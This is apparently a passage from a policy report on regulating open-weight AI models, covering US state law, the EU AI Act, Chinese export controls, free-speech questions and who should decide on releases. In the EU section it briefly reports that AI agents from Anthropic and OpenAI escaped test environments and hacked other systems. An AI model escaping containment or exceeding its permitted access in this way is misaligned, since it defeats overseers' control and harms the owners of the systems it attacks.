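California also requires large developers to send summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally to the state. This matters especially for closed labs, whose private models caused several of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed. The same law starts work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could open up computing power, a layer few outsiders can afford.

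New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

These state laws may face a federal challenge. An executive order of December 2025 seeks to discourage state AI laws and directs White House advisers to work with Congress on a single federal framework to override them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Congress would have to pass that framework, because an executive order can't repeal a state law.

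### The European Union's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its rules, unless their models are among the most powerful. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about its design and use, can skip the documentation. It must still publish the data summary, which gives outsiders some information about a layer most companies keep private.

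A model needs more than public weights to qualify for this relief. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that limit commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence should qualify. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because of its terms for larger hosts. The special conditions on GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open raise the same problem.

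A model loses the relief if the Act classes it as having "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

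A common approximation for the training computation is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the model uses all 405 billion of its weights for each token. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, almost four times the threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, but V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold, before adding R1's further training.

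Llama and R1 were both a few months behind the closed frontier when they were released, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Training compute is a useful first filter because it is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it is a poor measure of danger when developers are learning to get more capability from less compute. The Commission can also add models below the threshold individually, which reduces the problem if it does so before the developer publishes the weights.

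The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

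The first reported cases concern closed developers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. If they are right, European law is weakest on the kind of testing in which closed models have caused some of their clearest harm.

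The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This works for a hosted service but not for weights that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that governance frameworks weren't equipped to handle this problem. For open weights, the duty to test a model before release offers better protection.

Companies can also stay out of the European market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to the model from companies based in the EU. That protected Meta from some legal uncertainty but left European businesses without a model their American competitors could use.

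### China's openness with conditions

Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 drew attention for its support of open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that this support was only the first of Xi's four points on AI. The second called for stronger awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. China's 2023 rules for generative AI similarly give equal weight to development and security. Webster concludes that the government supports open models but hasn't decided how to balance these aims.

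Those 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in China. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, applies them and can require security assessments, which include checks on political content. A developer that only posts weights for people to run themselves isn't clearly offering such a service. But Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a release by legal or other means. He infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

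Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to restrict open models because dissidents could use them, though many observers expect it to. Chinese users have to verify their identity to reach any large audience online, so the authorities could probably trace an AI-assisted campaign. Running the strongest models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars of hardware. Webster considers a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a crackdown.

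In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or published papers, and it offers simplified licences for open-source exports. The ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

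The exemption covers models that people can already download. It may not cover a new model on the day its developer first publishes it, because until then the technology isn't public. If it doesn't, the simplified licence would give Beijing a chance to look at each important model before release. How much this matters depends on how simple the licence turns out to be and which models are listed.

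*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Open releases have nevertheless continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

The American order against Fable treated foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. The Chinese draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not access through websites, apps and APIs. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because a government can cut off a hosted service later but can't retrieve weights that have left the country. It would also let Chinese companies keep selling access to models that they no longer give away.

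### What could a ban reach?

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) and two co-authors ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could put it into practice. Khawam's answer for export controls is that they can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments can act on several layers of the AI stack, with very different results:

| Where a government acts | Example | What it can achieve | What it misses |
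|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | US ban on selling its most advanced AI chips to China | Slows the training of future models | Models that already exist |
| Rented computing | US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres | Makes it harder to train on chips in another country | Customers who hide their identity |
| A closed service | The order against Fable 5 | Cuts off users within hours | Stolen or downloaded weights |
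| Repositories and cloud hosts | The hosting liability Washington considered | Makes a model harder to find and to run at scale | Copies on foreign sites and private machines |
| Business and government use | The Pentagon's removal of DeepSeek | Reduces dependence on a foreign supplier | People who intend to break the law |
| Published weights | None in the three jurisdictions | Deters some law-abiding users | Nearly everyone who already has a copy |

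The chip controls have needed repeated changes to close gaps. The rules covered physical exports, so Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department required overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users, though this doesn't help if the customer is a front for somebody else. The department also tightened licensing for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) links the rule to suspicions that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

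Governments can more easily control the repositories that host models. A US law could make Hugging Face, an American company, remove Chinese models. But Alibaba runs its own large model-sharing site, ModelScope, and anyone can send files directly between computers. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for everyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't remove the ones on people's own machines.

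A ban on hosting would do more to limit large-scale use, since the biggest cloud companies wouldn't openly break American law. It would mainly hurt startups and small firms that can't afford their own hardware. A criminal group could still rent chips under a false name and run its own copy of a model, or use a host abroad.

The Entity List legally governs what companies send to a listed organisation, not what they download from it, although Axios describes listing a developer as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but wouldn't by itself make a downloaded copy of its models illegal. Cautious lawyers would probably still tell their clients to avoid the models.

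A rule on business use also has to define which models count as Chinese. The American coding tool Cursor has a model, Composer 2, built on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it says it "substantially retrained" and runs on its own systems. Airbnb runs its Chinese models only through American providers. A rule that covered every model derived from a Chinese one would apply to products that send no data to China, but companies could avoid a rule that covered only the originals by doing a little extra training.

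Published weights are the hardest layer to control. American export regulations generally exclude technology that anyone can get without restriction, such as files on a public website. Congress or the Commerce Department could write an exception, but the developer would then have to check who was downloading the weights. An article on Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access without effectively reducing foreign risks or doing much about misuse at home. That argument is persuasive for weights already in circulation, but a government with power over the developer can still prevent the release of an unpublished model.

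### Are weights protected speech?

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop publication, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing, known as prior restraints. Whether these protections cover weights is unsettled, because the leading cases concern software code that people wrote by hand.

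The case most favourable to open developers is *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling, though influential, is not binding.

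A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still barred a magazine from posting it. The judges reasoned that the government may regulate what a program does if the rule isn't aimed at the program's ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

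Weights fit this reasoning less well than source code does. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. Another Lawfare article takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity, or "pure speech", which would require the government to meet the strictest constitutional test.

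The argument that model weights are pure speech seems too broad. Learning from human writing enables a model to produce text, but also to break into a network, and the government has an ordinary interest in controlling its hacking ability. Weights do have some expressive uses, since researchers study and modify them to test ideas about how models work. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a more moderate position, that weights may sometimes raise constitutional issues but safety laws can still be upheld.

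The reason for a restriction could therefore matter as much as the legal status of weights. A law against releasing models that pass a defined test of hacking ability would resemble the law in *Corley*, because it would target what the model can do. A ban on Chinese models because of their political slant would be much harder to defend. Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad, even though Moonshot, in Beijing, has no First Amendment rights of its own. In 1965, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda.

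Another obstacle is that Congress has barred presidents from using the law behind most economic sanctions to block imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on that limit when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Judges haven't decided whether weights count as informational materials, but the limit gives some support to Sharma's doubt that a download ban would be lawful.

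Congress has more freedom than the president, as TikTok's later history shows. A 2024 law barred American app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The Court relied on the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. That reasoning would cover an app or API that sends data to China, but it applies poorly to model weights running on an American company's own machines, which need not send any data there.

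Even supporters of strict controls expect the form of a licensing system to matter. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still classifies restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, whether or not courts would require them. The usual protections, from a 1965 case on film censorship, are a short deadline for the decision, quick access to a judge, and a requirement that the government justify its refusal. Washington hasn't published its framework, so outsiders can't check whether it contains any of them.

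## Which layers should be open, and who should choose?

Even a fair licensing system for weights would govern only one layer of an AI system. Developers could make safety records and interfaces much more open with little added danger, and cheaper access to chips would help competition where free weights can't. Weights call for the most caution, but mainly when a model is both near the frontier and good at something dangerous. No single body has enough knowledge and independence to make all these choices.

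### Six layers

Nobel and colleagues treat openness as a means to an end, so they ask what opening each layer would achieve. One of their examples is a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair as she crosses a street at night. The training data would show whether it included enough night scenes and people in wheelchairs. Experts with the weights could look for a flaw in how the system ranks what it detects. The car's logs might show that it classified her as a shadow, or that it recognised her but braked too late.

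The logs are probably the most useful of these, and AI developers almost never share theirs. The data matter somewhat less than the example suggests, because an investigator can test on a dark track whether the car recognises wheelchairs at night. Data help explain a failure once someone has found it. Only the investigators need access to the files, not the public, so with every layer it matters who gets access as well as how much.

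| Layer | Safety gain from opening it | Safety cost | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Independent researchers can test models | Attackers and hostile states can train and run them | Large, because newcomers can train and serve models |
| Data | Auditors can find bias and illegal material | Private records and dangerous knowledge spread | Large for developers, though publishers may lose sales |
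| Code | More people can check and repair it | Small for most code | Moderate, because starting a project costs less |
| Weights | Researchers can study the model itself | Nobody can recall them or keep the safeguards on | Large among hosts, small among chipmakers |
| Safety records | Outsiders can check a developer's claims | Attackers learn where the filters are weak | Buyers can compare models, but paperwork burdens small firms |
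| Interfaces | Users can add safeguards or leave an unsafe supplier | Attackers can automate misuse more easily | Large, because customers can switch |

Opening compute mostly means giving more people affordable access to chips. Publishing safety tools achieves little if the people who want to use them have no machines to run them on. Owners can also cut off access to rented computing, which they can't do with weights and data once those are released. If someone using a university cluster turns out to be training a model to write malware, the staff can close the account. The main drawback is the expense. Even with cheap chips, developers still depend on Nvidia if they have written their programs for CUDA, the company's proprietary software.

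Open data let outsiders find problems that a developer missed or ignored. Because one widely used image dataset was public, researchers could check it, and they found thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Closed datasets may contain similar material. But once people have copied published health records or private photos, the developer can't recall them, just as it can't recall published weights. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training text also shouldn't publish the part it removed.

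Copyright law discourages even harmless disclosure. A developer that lists its data sources is easier for rights holders to sue than a competitor that keeps them secret. A large company can treat lawsuits as a running cost, but a single lawsuit could end a volunteer project. Nobel and colleagues discuss legal protection for components that others need to reproduce a model, and compulsory licences with lower fees for academic projects. Under compulsory licences, rights holders would at least be paid, though someone would have to set and collect the fees.

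Training code is easy to share, and sharing most of it does little harm. Together with the training data, it lets people check and rebuild a model they could otherwise only run. James Landay, quoted by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), says that open weights let people run a model, but that trusting and improving it takes full open source. He thinks American and Chinese labs are both nowhere near full open source.

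*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a middle course for weights, in which frontier labs publish small counterparts of their private models. Outsiders could then study a lab's methods without getting its strongest system. The small models would suit research on how training shapes a model's behaviour, but they would reveal less about abilities that appear only in the largest models, such as carrying out a long attack on a network.

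Safety records are the layer with the most room to open. There are good reasons to withhold test questions, filter settings and raw usage logs from the public, but they don't apply to test results, incident reports or explanations of release decisions. Developers can tune a model to pass a test whose questions they have seen. Makers of fake videos can train their software against a public detector until it no longer catches them, and the messaging app Signal keeps its spam filter private for a similar reason. Usage logs contain people's private conversations.

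Inspectors could see more than the public does. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recommends that developers file each complete safety report with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over what to remove from the public version. These measures would have helped readers of METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

Interfaces affect how hard it is to switch between models. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to data and tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. A company that connects its files this way can switch models without rebuilding every connection. Nobel and colleagues warn that large companies have often supported open standards while they were gaining users and then returned to private ones. A legal duty to keep interfaces compatible would prevent that,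 but regulators would have to keep up with the technical details. Open interfaces seem to add little safety risk, since attackers can already automate requests through an ordinary API.

### Open weights without affordable chips

Suppose renting enough chips to run a large open-weight model costs $20 an hour, or $480 a day, and a hosting company charges $1 per million tokens for the same model. At these invented prices, renting chips is cheaper only for a firm that processes more than 480 million tokens a day. A firm that processes 20 million would pay $20 a day to use the host, or $480 to run the model privately.

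Most small firms will have a host run the model for them, and so will give up much of the privacy and control that made open weights attractive. They still benefit from competition among hosts, but they would lose much of that benefit too if one or two cloud companies owned nearly all the chips.

Nobel and colleagues describe other cases in which one layer changes the value of another. American chip export controls make published weights less useful abroad and can push foreign users towards American cloud companies that can monitor them. An open layer can also strengthen a closed one. Apple adapted the open image generator Stable Diffusion to run well on its own chips, which gave people another reason to buy Apple's hardware. In November 2025 Google announced that its cloud customers would be able to run Hugging Face's open models on Google's chips, so those customers would depend less on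 Nvidia and more on Google.

Because of these interactions, Nobel and colleagues compare the choice of policy to a permutation problem. With only three possible positions for each of their eight components, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. They are right that nobody can predict all the effects, but a government doesn't need to compare thousands of combinations, because a few bottlenecks cause most of the harm to competition. For a startup that wants to sell an AI product, these are usually chips and access to customers. A government that wants more competition would do better to start with these bottlenecks than to press for another set of free model weights.

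### What would each proposal change?

Today, the developer usually decides alone which layers to open. Thinking Machines defends a careful version of this, with thorough tests, staged releases and help for defenders. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* examines OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss after comparing it with existing models. The article says this approach seems sensible, but objects that the models used for comparison keep changing and that nobody outside the company oversaw the process. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models may also have been safe, but the public had to take the companies' word for it.

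Anthropic and OpenAI both want compulsory federal tests, but they would give the testers different powers. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that a developer could also release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI's staff and budget would therefore limit how much the test mattered.

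Khan finds other gaps in the blueprint. It doesn't define "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. It would override state laws on the same risks, which Congress could do quickly, but the federal tests might take years to develop. It also relies on private auditors, a profession that would have to be built from scratch. Khan suggests that government staff might do the work faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier labs to examine.

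The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* opposes compulsory tests for open models. It argues that people will fine-tune a published model and connect it to new tools, so the official result could be out of date within days and still reassure users. Testers can partly address this by fine-tuning a model for harmful uses before they judge it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they can't foresee every tool that someone will add. The article also argues that legal costs would favour the largest companies and delays would favour China. Tech Policy Press published the opposite view, that Congress should include open models in any permanent testing programme.

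Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer, who could publish a model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. Most testing plans instead allow publication unless the tests reveal a serious danger. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A model above the thresholds could go to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank screens scientists who want its medical data, or into a sandbox, where people can use the model without handling its weights. Some models might never become safe enough to publish.

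### Weights in exchange for antitrust protection

Frontier labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and a joint promise to pause development could look like a cartel cutting its output. Felstead (2025) also lists dividing up markets and sharing information as concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025 without an exemption, but Lawfare notes that it covered only public models, possibly because the companies feared closer scrutiny if they shared unreleased ones.

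People disagree about whether the labs need this antitrust protection. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request a ruse.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes that labs using the protection commit in return to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Labs would choose whether to join, and independent evaluators would assess each model's risks and decide whether it was safe to release. The schedule would let developers plan products around American releases, which now come too irregularly for that.

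Whether anyone used the models would depend on the delay. If labs published each model a year after launch, and Chinese open models stayed about four months behind the frontier, the American models would arrive eight months behind their Chinese competitors. Many customers might still prefer the American models, since tests have found Chinese models easier to manipulate, but the most demanding customers would not. A three-month delay would make the releases more attractive, but models that close to the frontier are also the most likely to fail a risk evaluation.

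The trade also ties whether labs may cooperate to whether they publish older models, though Congress could decide the two separately. If cooperation leads labs to fix prices, free copies of older models won't fully compensate their customers. If it is harmless and makes everyone safer, there is a case for allowing it even if the labs publish nothing.

### Responsibility for what each person controls

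In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the widely used open source website builder Drupal and supports open weights, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the moment of release. He would make developers responsible for testing and release, repositories for the origin and integrity of the files, product builders for what a system can reach and when a person must approve its actions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk.

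Buytaert would still let a government block a release, but only if evidence showed that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than send people to another country or website. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or comparable damage to whole systems. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to.

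American liability law currently does almost the opposite. Nobel and colleagues explain that a developer that publishes weights "as is" may have a strong defence because it gave up control. Open source licences disclaim liability, courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, and a victim may struggle to connect the developer to a crime committed with an altered copy. A developer that publishes its internal safety tests, however, gives plaintiffs evidence of what it knew. Buytaert's principle would improve on this only if courts counted the decision to publish as a form of control, because developers could otherwise escape responsibility by releasing more.

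### Changing the market around the models

Competition rules could open other layers without deciding who may publish weights. Nobel and colleagues consider requiring large suppliers to offer competitors fair terms, requiring different companies' products to work together, and barring one company from operating at several layers of the stack. Regulators could also treat false claims of openness as deceptive advertising. Separating the layers would be the most drastic of these measures and would sacrifice efficiency, because some inventions need close coordination between chips, models and applications. Requiring compatible interfaces seems a better first step, since it would help customers switch suppliers without breaking up companies.

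Governments could also pay for open systems. In *Public AI*, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) propose public computing and a new public institution to coordinate the work, so that at least one fully open source model stays close to the frontier. They rank AI projects on six levels by how public they are. Meta's release of PyTorch is on the lowest level because a company controls it. Ai2's OLMo is on the fifth because it is fully open but depends on commercial computing. Spain's Alia, which uses public data, models and computers, is on the sixth.

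The idea has support in the United States too. Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backs a call for industry, universities and government to invest more in open models, and Hedlin wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. Public money would help most with computing, data and expensive safety research. If a public lab's model were good at hacking, the lab would have to decide whether to release it, just as a private lab would, and the officials who funded it would have their own reasons to want it released.

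### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a firm with 40 employees, $20 million in annual revenue and about the same in assets trains a model called Kestrel. It is three months behind the best closed models, including at hacking, and it can break into a well-defended company network. Other open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months at hacking. If the firm publishes Kestrel, attackers get this level of ability one to four months earlier.

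That is also roughly the most time defenders could gain from blocking Kestrel alone. The table shows what would probably happen to Kestrel in the United States, assuming courts could review official decisions as usual.

| Rule | What opens, and when | Who pays | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | The weights, whenever the firm chooses | The firm pays for tests, and victims bear most of the harm | Nobody outside the firm |
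| Compulsory tests with a power to block | A monitored service first, and the weights once defences improve | The firm, or taxpayers if officials run the tests | The firm, in court |
| Proof of safety before release | A sandbox and access for verified researchers, then perhaps the weights | The firm, which has to run the access system | The firm, to a review panel or court |
| Antitrust trade | The weights at once if the firm stays out, or after an evaluation if it joins | The firm, or a public fund for evaluations | The firm, if it fails the evaluation |
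| Responsibility follows control | The weights at once, unless both of Buytaert's conditions hold | Everyone pays for the duties they control | The firm if officials block it, while victims could sue |

Compulsory tests would burden this firm much more than a large lab. If an evaluation costs $1 million, that is 5% of the firm's annual revenue and about 0.0015% of Anthropic's. If the evaluation takes three months, Kestrel will be six months behind the frontier when it is released instead of three. Basing the fee on revenue and setting a short deadline for the evaluation would reduce both problems. The exemption Anthropic wants for less capable models would presumably not cover Kestrel, even though a small firm built it.

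If OpenAI's plan applied instead, the firm could publish Kestrel even after a bad result. The evaluation would still be useful if CAISI quickly told software makers and hospitals what the model could do.

The antitrust trade would probably not affect the firm directly. It has less to gain than Google or OpenAI from coordinating with other labs, so it could stay out and publish when it liked. But it would have to compete with free models from the labs that joined. Customers would pay less, but a small developer that hoped to make money from open weights might go out of business.

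Lawsuits alone would give the firm too little reason to be careful. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Kestrel leads to $500 million in damage. The expected harm is $5 million, but the firm can't lose more than its $20 million in assets, so its own expected loss is only $200,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow the difference and give the insurer a reason to examine the model before release. It might also keep small developers out, because an insurer that couldn't estimate the risk would charge a lot or refuse coverage.

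Buytaert's conditions would probably allow the release. Breaking into one company's network is a serious crime but not a catastrophe, and blocking Kestrel would gain at most a few months. The answer could change if testers showed that Kestrel could shut down hospitals or power stations across a country.

Fair-access rules would help the firm find companies to host Kestrel, but they could also force a cloud company to host a model it considered dangerous. The law would therefore need a safety exception. A cloud company that sells its own models would be tempted to use that exception against competitors, so someone else should confirm that the danger is real.

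For a model like Kestrel, the best rule seems to be one that lets officials delay its release for a limited time. They could test it within weeks, publish the result and, if necessary, hold the weights back while the most exposed organisations repaired their systems. Another open-weight model would probably catch up within about four months, and a longer delay would keep hurting the firm after that. The limit would need to be revised regularly as this catch-up time changed. It would be too short for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

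### Who is fit to decide?

Each candidate for this role has a different weakness:

| Who decides | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Best on their own models | Severe | Mainly to owners and customers | Their own products everywhere, competitors' nowhere |
| Regulators | Fair, but dependent on the labs for access and methods | Political pressure and lobbying | To legislators and courts | Mostly national |
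| Courts | Limited on technology, strong on evidence and procedure | Usually low | Published reasons and appeals | Mostly national |
| Independent experts | Strong within their own fields | Some depend on labs for work or access | Weak unless they publish their reasoning | Can cooperate anywhere but can't compel anyone |
| International bodies | Borrowed from their members | Rivalry between governments | Distant from voters | Widest, if the main AI powers join |
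| The public | Limited on technology, best on which risks people accept | Varied, and rarely commercial | Direct when people vote | National |

Companies know the most about these systems, but they also have the most to gain from deciding which layers are open. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. A small firm that judges its own model safe also has a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to have someone else check.

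Regulators can check, but they might learn how to do it from the companies they regulate. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the labs whose models it measures. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would make that influence easier to see. Secrecy makes the problem worse, and it also makes it hard for firms to appeal against standards they haven't read. In October 2026, Conner said outsiders didn't even know who had access to the White House's review framework.

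Independent experts are less tied to a company's sales, but they don't always agree. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biology, by the US National Academies and RAND. Both found that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise. RAND examined general language models and was much more alarmed than the Academies, which concentrated on specialised tools for designing biological molecules. A regulator that had consulted only one of them might have chosen a very different policy. Experts should therefore publish their disagreements and leave decisions about acceptable risk to someone voters can remove.

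Courts are better at reviewing decisions than making them. Judges can check whether officials followed the law, considered the evidence and treated similar companies alike. A lawsuit over harm usually comes too late to affect the release that caused it, but the threat of being sued can make the next developer more careful.

Only international bodies could solve the problem of reach, but they currently have the least power of the candidates. Özcan and colleagues suggest learning from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly assess whether new chemistry could weaken the treaty. An AI equivalent could agree on test methods and share results long before governments trusted it to block anything. AISI and CAISI took a small step in this direction by testing Kimi K3 together. But a body without China would have no authority over most of the leading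 open-weight developers.

Asking the public whether AI should be "open" would produce an answer that is hard to use, because some people would be thinking of free chatbots and others of published safety tests. Few would know how a model that translates recipes differs from one that breaks into networks. A citizens' assembly gives randomly selected people time to hear experts and debate one another. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens studied abortion law before the country's 2018 referendum. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. That exercise covered how a model should behave, a question the company chose.

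An assembly couldn't evaluate Kestrel in time, but it could advise legislators on how much extra danger people would accept in return for cheaper AI and less dependence on a few companies. Experts have no special authority to answer that question. Legislators could turn the answer into a threshold for review. Developers would still decide for themselves below that threshold, and a regulator would decide above it, using tests from independent experts. The regulator would have to meet a deadline and publish its reasons, and its decision could be appealed quickly to a court.

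Most of the other layers don't need a separate decision for each model. Legislators can require large developers to publish safety results, competition authorities can enforce compatible interfaces, and governments can fund computing. Small developers should have lighter duties unless their models are as capable as the largest labs'. A national regulator would still have no power over weights published abroad, so shared tests and agreed release delays would be worth pursuing even if they covered only the most dangerous models.
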